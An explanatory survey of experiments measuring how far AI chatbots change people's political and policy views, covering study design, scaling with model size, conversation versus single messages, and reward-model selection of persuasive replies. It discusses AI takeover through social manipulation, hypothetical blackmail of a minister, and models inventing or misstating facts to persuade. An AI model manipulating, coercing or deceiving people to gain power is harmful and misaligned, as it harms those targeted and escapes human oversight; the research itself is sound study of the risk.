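# How far AI systems can persuade and manipulate people: the evidence and its limits

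## Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and how their effects are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence systems, mostly chatbots, to change what people think or do. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text. Since 2023, researchers have run controlled experiments in which people exchange arguments with a chatbot about a policy, candidate, conspiracy theory or charity, and have measured how much their views or behaviour changed.

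Advertisers and campaign managers have reason to care about the results, but the larger worry is that an AI system that could reliably persuade the people who control armies, budgets and computer systems might gain power without any force of its own. It might persuade a minister to sign an order, a chief executive to approve a purchase, or an administrator to hand over a password. It is an open question whether that could happen, and how much experiments on ordinary volunteers can reveal about it.

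### Origins of the claim

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. One is social manipulation, and the others include hacking, strategizing and technology research. The system would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The guide also relays an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom is too quick to assume that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them, and Davis suggests that a supercomputer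 might stand in the same relation to humans.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did much to popularize the phrase "superhuman persuasion". On 25 October 2023 he predicted in a post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence surpassed that of humans, and that this might have "very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. In the post, Altman did not define superhuman persuasion or say how to measure it.

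Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman imagined a variant in which the whole world talks to one model that learns from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something", though neither the model nor its makers intend it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

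The blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a similar disagreement. A friend of the writer argued that there is mostly an efficient market for power, because people adapt to new tricks and society pushes back, whereas a computer can run normally one minute and be hacked the next. The writer replied that some historical figures had taken over nations, so a very capable AI system could pick one or more human proxies and help them do the same. This sets a much lower bar than Bostrom's, since the system would only have to match the most successful politicians. But the argument leaves out the many equally gifted talkers who tried and failed, and without them nobody can tell how much of the success came from persuasion rather than luck and circumstance.

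### Three kinds of influence

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude, belief or action by giving reasons or information that the person can examine and reject. A chatbot might, for instance, show a minister genuine figures on hospital waiting times and argue from them for a larger budget. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, as when the chatbot invents the figures. Coercion uses threats. For example, the chatbot might tell the minister that it will publish her private messages unless she approves the budget. Refusing would then harm her whether or not she thinks the budget is a good idea.

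Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in much the same way, and adds that people often conflate the two. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) instead uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, and "influence" as the wider term that also includes coercion. It groups rational persuasion with manipulation because people or AI systems instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix honest and dishonest methods, and there may be no clear line between them. The standard example of a method that is hard to classify is presenting true facts selectively.

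In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the factual claims that human and AI persuaders made in their experiments. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). So a persuasion experiment can contain a fair amount of misinformation that participants do not notice. Whether that amounts to manipulation depends on whether the falsehoods are deceptions or mistakes, which a fact-check cannot determine.

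The distinction matters even though its edges are blurred, because evidence about one kind of influence is a poor guide to the others. The blackmailed minister signs while still believing that the budget is a mistake, so a survey of her attitudes would show no change. Coercion also depends more on leverage than on eloquence, so even a clumsy writer with a compromising file may succeed. An experiment in which AI systems persuaded people poorly would therefore give little reassurance about blackmail. Conversely, a model may greatly change people's views on a policy that has good arguments behind it and still be unable to persuade an official to hand over access to a weapons system, because good arguments for doing that are scarce. Defences differ as well, since a habit of checking facts helps against invented figures but not against threats.

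### How a standard experiment works

Most of the evidence concerns persuasion, and most of it comes from variations on one experimental design. In a good example of this design, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant first answered three questions, on scales from 0 to 100, about how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. The average of the three answers measured their starting attitude.

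Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to a condition. In the treatment conditions, the persuadee held a text conversation with a persuader, either a human or an AI system, without learning which. In the active control, the persuadee chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. Conversations on the policies had two to ten exchanges and typically took about 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee answered the three questions again.

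Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured, because chance alone decides who talks to the persuader. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the conversation or from chance. The control group is necessary because people often change their answers when asked a second time, for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Unlike a control group that does nothing, an active control also removes any effect of simply spending fifteen minutes with a friendly AI system.

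The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

effect = (mean rating after treatment) − (mean rating after control)

Suppose 1,000 people in the treatment group end at an average of 58 and 1,000 in the control group at 50. The effect is 8 points. To judge how much of it could be due to chance, researchers compute a standard error from the spread of the ratings. If the standard deviation in each group is 25 points, the standard error is √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000), or about 1.1. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured effect, from 5.8 to 10.2 points. If the researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

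The first rating makes the estimate more precise, because much of the spread in final ratings reflects where people began, and a statistical model can remove that part. If starting attitudes correlate at 0.8 with final ones, the remaining spread in the example falls from 25 points to 15, and the margin of error falls from 2.2 points to 1.3. Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for the first rating, the issue and the number of conversations the persuadee had already held, and they account for the same people appearing more than once. They estimate an effect of 4.7 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 6.1, when ordinary members of the public act as persuaders.

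In a preregistration, researchers file a dated plan of their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data, so that they cannot later pick whichever outcome looks best. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four experiments, but not the follow-up survey of participants months later. Dropouts can also make persuasion look stronger than it was, for example if people annoyed by a conversation leave before the final question. In the first experiment, about 5% of matched participants left early, at somewhat different rates across conditions. The researchers recalculated the gap between AI and human persuaders under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and the gap remained.

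Safeguards of this kind do not make the volunteers representative of people outside the study, because the volunteers had agreed to take part, were paid to pay attention, and were talking to strangers.

### What an average can hide

An effect of 10 points is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Simon reports shifts of roughly this size from conversations with AI systems. He compares such a shift to that of someone who enters a bar mildly against beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. The comparison fits if everyone moves a little, but the same average could also arise if a few people moved a lot and the rest did not move.

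Suppose 100 people all start at 20 on the scale, firmly opposed to a proposal, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. If all of them move up 10 points, they end at 30 and nobody supports the proposal. If 20 of them move up 50 points and the other 80 stay at 20, the average shift is still 10 points, but 20 people are now at 70 and support it.

This difference matters to someone who wants to win over one particular official. If everybody moves slightly, a single conversation cannot win over an official who starts at 20. If a few people move a great deal, the persuader has a one-in-five chance. A persuader who can approach five such officials and needs only one of them will then succeed about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, if their reactions are independent). For people who are already wavering, the uniform shift is more effective. If they start at 45, a uniform shift of 10 points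 moves all of them across the line, while the concentrated shift still moves only a fifth of them across.

Researchers cannot easily tell from an experiment whether a shift in opinion is spread across many people or concentrated in a few, because they cannot observe what the same person would have answered without the conversation. The spread of the ratings gives a clue, since a concentrated shift makes ratings vary far more in the treated group than in the control group. Some researchers also count how many people change sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of those who began opposed to a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. This measure is closer to what matters for a single target, but it counts a move from 49 to 51 the same as a move from 5 to 95.

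### How much ordinary political persuasion achieves

An effect of a few points is larger than the average effect of professional campaign advertisements in a large study of the 2016 US presidential election. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from that campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, a representative sample of Americans watched campaign advertisements or, as a placebo, an advertisement for car insurance. On average, the campaign advertisements moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

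The three political scientists looked for differences hidden by those averages and mostly did not find them. Attack and promotional advertisements performed about equally well, as did advertisements shown to Democrats, Republicans and independents. The *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* puts the largest positive estimate from a single week at 0.43 scale points, almost nine times the average. Samples of a thousand people produce such results by chance, and a researcher who had run only that week's experiment might have reported a remarkably powerful advertisement. The same caution applies to any single small study of AI persuasion.

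Small effects can still do harm. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock remarks that effects of this size could decide a close election. Slight shifts can add up across millions of voters. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attempt to persuade one person, such as a minister.

Field experiments in real campaigns have found even smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine of their own with a canvassing organization. Within two months of a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that contact persuades about 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought defensible was 1 in 175. Rival campaigns did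 not cancel out the effects, because the experiments randomized individuals and an opponent could not know whom to target in reply. Kalla and Broockman explain the result by arguing that by election day voters have absorbed the arguments they care to absorb and rely on party labels for the rest. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect on vote share in a later field experiment on digital advertisements that gathered more than 1.1 million impressions.

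Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where no party label guides the choice. It also persuaded people many months before a general election when researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded before polling day. The average effect can also be near zero even when a minority of voters are persuaded. Some campaigns found persuadable voters by running experiments early and then concentrating on the groups that had responded. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this targeting yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

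These exceptions matter for any comparison with AI. A typical AI experiment asks about a policy with no party label, far from any election, and measures the effect within minutes. Human campaigners also succeed under similar conditions. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, far more than in the doorstep results, and a good deal of that effect was due to the setting. A gap between 10 points for a chatbot and zero for a canvasser therefore reflects differences in the tests as much as in the persuaders.

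### Three senses of "ceiling"

People who argue about whether AI persuasion has an upper limit often have different limits in mind.

One ceiling is the largest effect that a single conversation could have, however good the system. It is partly arithmetic, because a person who starts at 85 out of 100 can rise by at most 15 points. It also depends on how far people will move in one conversation, which has to be measured. If better models stopped producing larger shifts, that would suggest a limit.

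A separate, relative measure compares AI systems with the best human persuaders, and this is the natural reading of Altman's word "superhuman". If the best human advocate moved people by 3 points and an AI system moved them by 5, the system would be superhuman, but its effect would still be small. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversation. This shows that human skill is not the upper limit in that medium, but not how much more persuasive the systems could become.

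Bostrom's claim is about power over consequential decisions. No rating scale measures that power directly, and it depends on much besides skill in conversation. The system first has to reach the person, and Simon considers getting someone's attention harder than persuading them once they are listening. The person must then be able to act without colleagues, courts or rivals undoing the decision. A system could outargue every human and still gain no such power because no minister reads its messages. A mediocre persuader could gain a great deal of power by talking to hundreds of millions of people every week and leaning the same way in every conversation.

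## Experiments with single written messages

In early experiments on AI persuasion, participants read one text of about 200 words, written by a language model or a person, and then rated a policy. They could not ask questions or raise objections, so the format was more like a campaign email or a social media post than a conversation. These experiments produced the first estimates of how persuasive AI systems are compared with human writers, and of how much more persuasive larger models are.

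### Parity with ordinary writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022. The results first appeared in 2023 as a preprint, before peer review. The experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's predecessors to GPT-4. In the first experiment, 1,203 people read either a message in favour of banning smoking in public places or, in the control group, a text on a neutral subject such as the history of skiing. GPT-3 wrote 50 of the messages. People recruited online who already supported the ban wrote another 50, competing for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive one.

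GPT-3's messages raised support for the ban by 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human ones by 2.4. Neither difference between the AI and human messages was distinguishable from zero. The third experiment used no human-written messages. Its AI messages shifted people's views by about 3 points on average across four policies, including a carbon tax and automatic voter registration.

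In the assault-weapons experiment, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Across the two experiments with human writers, readers rated the writers behind the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, while the human writers seemed more likely to tell stories. In an exploratory analysis, Bai and colleagues also found that the AI messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. Each extra 10 points of initial support went with about half a point more movement, so part of the average effect came from supporters becoming firmer rather than from opponents changing their minds.

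In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared successive models with each other as well as with people. The experiment had 3,832 participants and used 56 claims on topics where few people have settled views, such as rules for space exploration or for emotional AI companions. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated it again. Each newer generation of Claude shifted ratings more than the one before. Human writers had the highest score, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, was not statistically significant.

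Anthropic's control is weaker than the one Bai and colleagues used. Its control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their ratings. But people are surer about the freezing point of water than about AI companions, so these results cannot show how much ratings of an open question change when people are simply asked twice. Anthropic also acknowledged that some participants may have reported a shift because they thought the researchers wanted one. These problems affect the size of the shifts more than the ranking of the models, since every model was tested with the same procedure.

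Anthropic gave its models four instructions. The one that produced the most persuasive messages overall allowed the models to invent facts, statistics and sources, so an average across the four mixes persuasion with manipulation.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the work by Bai and colleagues. It expressed each gap between AI and human persuaders in standard deviations to make studies with different scales comparable. The average gap was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap is half a point, and the interval runs from AI being about 1 point less persuasive than humans to about 2 points more persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence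 more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) had earlier found rough equality across 121 experiments, but its "AI agents" included virtual assistants and robot journalists, so this is weak evidence about language models.

The results behind the average of 0.02 vary considerably, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested whether the results depended on the model, the topic, and whether people read one message or held a conversation. None of these factors made a significant difference by itself, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

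That 82% deserves little confidence, because the analysis fits six coefficients to only 12 results. A model with that many coefficients can fit so few results closely by chance, as Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn. The model also ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The advantage of conversation is more credible because later experiments tested it directly.

Some of the seven studies used amateur human persuaders, while others used existing propaganda or messages from government agencies. The search for studies ended in May 2025. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than expert persuaders in text conversation, so the parity in the early evidence is not an upper limit. *Leading and Misleading* (Hayes and Meader, 2026) reports that AI authors also beat human authors who received the same prompt, though by a smaller margin on attitudes and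 behaviour than on other measures. It is a conference poster, so it is weak evidence for a claim about written messages in general.

### Tailoring the message to its reader

Even if a model's generic messages were only as persuasive as those of amateurs, the model might still gain an advantage by writing a different message for each reader. Political campaigns use personal data to choose which voter sees which message, a practice called microtargeting. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Language models make it cheap to write a new message for each voter as well.

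Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested microtargeted messages on 8,587 Americans. Participants first gave ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. For most of them, GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on the spot, using between one and nine of those facts. Others read a generic message. Another group read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to false traits, which shows whether the accuracy of the tailoring matters. The control group read nothing.

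The effects, in percentage points relative to the control group, were as follows.

| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to true traits | Tailored to false traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message did at least as well as the tailored one, and on China and NATO it did significantly better. Each extra fact added 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Support for renewable energy was already very high, so no message could raise it much.

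Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best arguments for a policy may persuade nearly everyone. GPT-4's messages may also misrepresent what, say, older religious Democrats believe, or reduce them to a stereotype that puts individual readers off. Messages tailored to false traits had only half the effect of generic ones, which fits the idea that badly aimed tailoring makes a message less persuasive.

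The null result covers one model, one way of instructing it, and the kind of facts found in a voter database. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that the result does not show that personalization is ineffective, and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

Later evidence is mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Psychologists who match advertisements to personality rather than demographics report more positive results. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies of such advertisements in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive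 advantage*, found that the advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that personalization added 0.4 points in conversations.

### Model size and persuasive effect

The rise in persuasiveness that Anthropic found across generations of Claude does not isolate the effect of model size, because each generation also differed from the last in training data and post-training (further training that shapes a finished base model's behaviour, for example to make it follow instructions). The effect of size was a concern because developers were building ever larger models.

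In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) set out to isolate the effect of model size. They took 22 openly available models from five families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The researchers gave each of these models the same post-training, on 10,000 general examples of instructions and good answers. They also added two leading commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers do not disclose their sizes, and assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

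Each of the 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. Three quarters of them read one AI message, 5% read a message by a human researcher, and 20% read nothing. All participants then rated the policy on four questions.

The average effect of a message was 5.8 points. The preregistered analysis fitted a straight line between the effect and the natural logarithm of model size:

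effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of parameters)

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in model size adds the same amount, about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln(10)). Given the uncertainty in the slope, the true figure could be between 1.5 and 4.3 points. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points.

Returns diminish because each equal gain requires adding ten times as many parameters as the last. Increasing a model from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 63 billion and yields 2.9 points. The next 2.9 points require another 630 billion. On a graph with a linear axis for model size, the curve climbs steeply among the smallest models and then looks almost flat.

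Comparisons between individual models showed even smaller differences. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, although the fitted slope predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would beat one of that size by 4.7 points. No model significantly beat the human messages. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, because each small model had only about 350 readers. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the comparison with Claude 3 Opus has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so a real advantage of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

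### From diminishing returns to a ceiling

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), a preprint, reported that persuasiveness grows with the logarithm of model size and that there is an "imminent ceiling" on what extra size could add. Strictly speaking, these claims conflict because a logarithmic curve never levels off, so the ceiling needs other evidence. On that curve, two more tenfold increases from 300 billion parameters would add another 5.8 points, as much as the average message achieved in the experiment.

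For the published version, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted five functions relating model size to persuasion, using participants' individual answers. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which rises and then approaches a maximum. Extended beyond the data, it implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would gain only 1.25 points. A power law, which keeps rising, would have implied a gain of perhaps 5 points.

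The curves behind these forecasts fit the data almost equally well. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. They did not preregister this comparison and describe it as exploratory. The log-logistic curve gains support if the commercial models have 1.7 trillion parameters, far more than assumed, because their much greater size then made them only slightly more persuasive. Even so, a forecast for models a hundred times larger depends on small differences in how well the curves fit 24 models.

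Larger models may have been more persuasive because they more often completed the basic task. The researchers gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Small models, such as one with 70 million parameters, often failed. Models that averaged 2 points or less appeared to have no persuasive effect, while between 2.5 and 3 points the effect rose steeply. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the relation between model size and persuasion shrank towards zero. Message length, reading difficulty, and moral or emotional language did not predict persuasiveness.

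So larger models may have persuaded better mainly because they wrote coherent messages on the right topic. This explains the steep early part of the curve well, but it is a weaker guide to what comes next. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores, and the score doesn't measure anything above basic competence, so a dull but coherent essay and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that they did not randomize the scores, so coherence may accompany some other quality that they did not measure.

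The published paper makes a more cautious claim than the preprint. It refers to an "effective ceiling" that may come soon, and limits the claim to single political messages from models that were not trained to persuade and had no information about the reader.

### How far the ceiling extends

The scaling study left out several ways of making a model more persuasive. The researchers gave the models plain requests for a persuasive argument of about 200 words and did not optimize any model for the task. They estimate a ceiling of roughly 12 points in their setting, and say that a model trained for persuasion might exceed it even if their curve is correct.

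Later work supports that reservation. In the conversation experiments of 2025, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, whereas a tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports large gains for small models from targeted training. But those gains were measured with automated tests, and Anthropic had found that automated scores matched human judgments of persuasiveness poorly.

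The format also limits persuasion, because a writer with 200 words has to guess the reader's objections and can answer only a few of them. In the same 2025 experiments, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. A plateau in the persuasiveness of short messages therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models' overall ability to persuade has plateaued.

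All the models in the scaling study also date from 2024 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models from 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found older models indistinguishable from them in persuasiveness. A curve based on model size cannot predict such gains if they come from better training methods rather than more parameters.

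The finding has held up better for short messages alone. The 2025 figures imply that static messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people by about 7.2 and 6.9 points, although outside estimates suggest GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much computing power to train. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments, but it gives no sign that the larger model writes more persuasive 200-word messages.

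## Experiments with political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest test of how much conversation adds to a written message. In three preregistered experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 complete responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Nineteen language models argued for 707 positions on British political issues in more than 91,000 conversations.

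As in the standard design, participants gave ratings from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, but they also explained their view in their own words. Software randomly chose which model they talked to, which rhetorical strategy the model followed, and whether it received information about them, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature contributed. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

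Across the combinations tested, the average shift was 9.4 points towards the model's position. Some participants in the first and third experiments read a 200-word message instead of chatting. Conversation shifted participants 2.9 points more than the message for GPT-4o and 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5, which the researchers report as gains of 41% and 52%. They also report that GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, which would make the gain for that model 48%. Argyle and colleagues found earlier that year that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but their experiments were smaller and could more easily have missed a gain of this size.

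The "levers" in the title are the features that a developer or campaigner could change to make a chatbot more persuasive. The estimates below are in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Change | Effect before the change | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
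| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

### Model size and commercial post-training

The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in its initial training. The largest model, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute has a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.1. The gain was slightly larger, at 1.8 points, among open models that the team had post-trained identically.

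A flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale, so the conversations showed no sign of the levelling off that the earlier study of single messages had suggested.

However, the trend line predicts the persuasiveness of the strongest models poorly. Among the commercial models, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Grok-3 had about twelve times the estimated compute of GPT-4o, yet it moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, also much larger than GPT-4o, moved them by 10.5.

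On the fitted line, a developer would need about 160 times more compute to gain the 3.5 points that new post-training added to GPT-4o (10 to the power of 3.5/1.59). Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change in post-training caused the gain, or whether OpenAI intended to affect persuasion. This makes persuasiveness hard to forecast, because an update can increase it more than two generations of larger models would, and the increase can't be predicted from published figures on model size.

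### How a reward model picks persuasive replies

The team also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. The simpler one is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers trained two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 405 billion parameters, on more than 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This training added 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, so the chatbot's replies contained little worth imitating.

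The other method uses a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's work. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations whose outcomes they knew, so that it learned to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. During a new conversation, each turn went as follows:

1. The persuadee sends a message.
2. The persuading model drafts 12 different replies (20 in the third experiment).
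3. The reward model reads the conversation with each draft attached and predicts the resulting change of opinion.
4. The software sends the draft with the highest prediction and discards the rest.

The persuading model itself learns nothing in this process. All the benefit comes from choosing among things it might have written anyway, and an idealized calculation shows what that benefit depends on. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve, then

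gain per reply ≈ r × s × m

where r is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the drafts' true persuasiveness, s is the standard deviation of that persuasiveness, and m is the number of standard deviations by which the best draft exceeds the average one. For 12 drafts m is about 1.6, and for 20 drafts about 1.9. Writing more drafts therefore helps only slowly. If the drafts are all much alike, s is close to zero and choosing among them gains almost nothing.

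The method worked much better on the open models. On commercial models, it produced no gain in the second experiment and a gain of 0.8 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because commercial post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from.

The improvement of the small Llama model has the widest implications. The reward model raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop without an AI company's permission, so a large developer could bar its own models from propaganda campaigns and still have no influence over this one. The gain could also be larger than the experiment shows, because the reward model could only choose among drafts that followed the same rhetorical strategy.

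### Facts, stories and personal data

In each conversation, the persuading model received one of eight instructions. One was just to be as persuasive as possible. Five others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to what other people think, imitate parliamentary debate, or choose freely among all the techniques. The last two, deep canvassing and moral reframing, came from research on difficult political conversations. In deep canvassing, the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens, while moral reframing ties a position to the listener's own values.

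The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points, while deep canvassing and moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic one. The researchers mention that a chatbot asking about someone's feelings may seem less sincere than a volunteer on the doorstep, so this result does not show that those techniques are weak when people use them.

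Personalization had little effect, even when the models had far more information about participants than a voter database contains. Depending on the experiment, the team put the participant's rating and written reasons into the instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations that included such data, or gave the data to the reward model. In the last two cases, the data also covered age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. No method added more than 1 point. But the comparison probably understates the value of adapting to the individual, because even a model without a profile could respond to what the participant typed.

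To find out why some instructions worked better, the researchers counted fact-checkable claims. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 of them from the conversations, and its counts on a sample of 198 messages agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The reward model also tended to increase the number of claims where it increased persuasion. The team estimated that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between all the conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

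Those percentages do not establish that making more claims caused the greater persuasion, because models were randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone, structure or apparent confidence. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so it could be almost absent or almost perfect. Still, the pattern recurred across instructions, training methods and participants' reports of how much they had learned. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues returned to claim density as an explanation for why AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

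### More claims and more errors

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instructions to use facts, GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model reduced accuracy less, by about 2 points among the Llama models. Fine-tuning on successful conversations improved accuracy by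 5 points but left persuasion unchanged.

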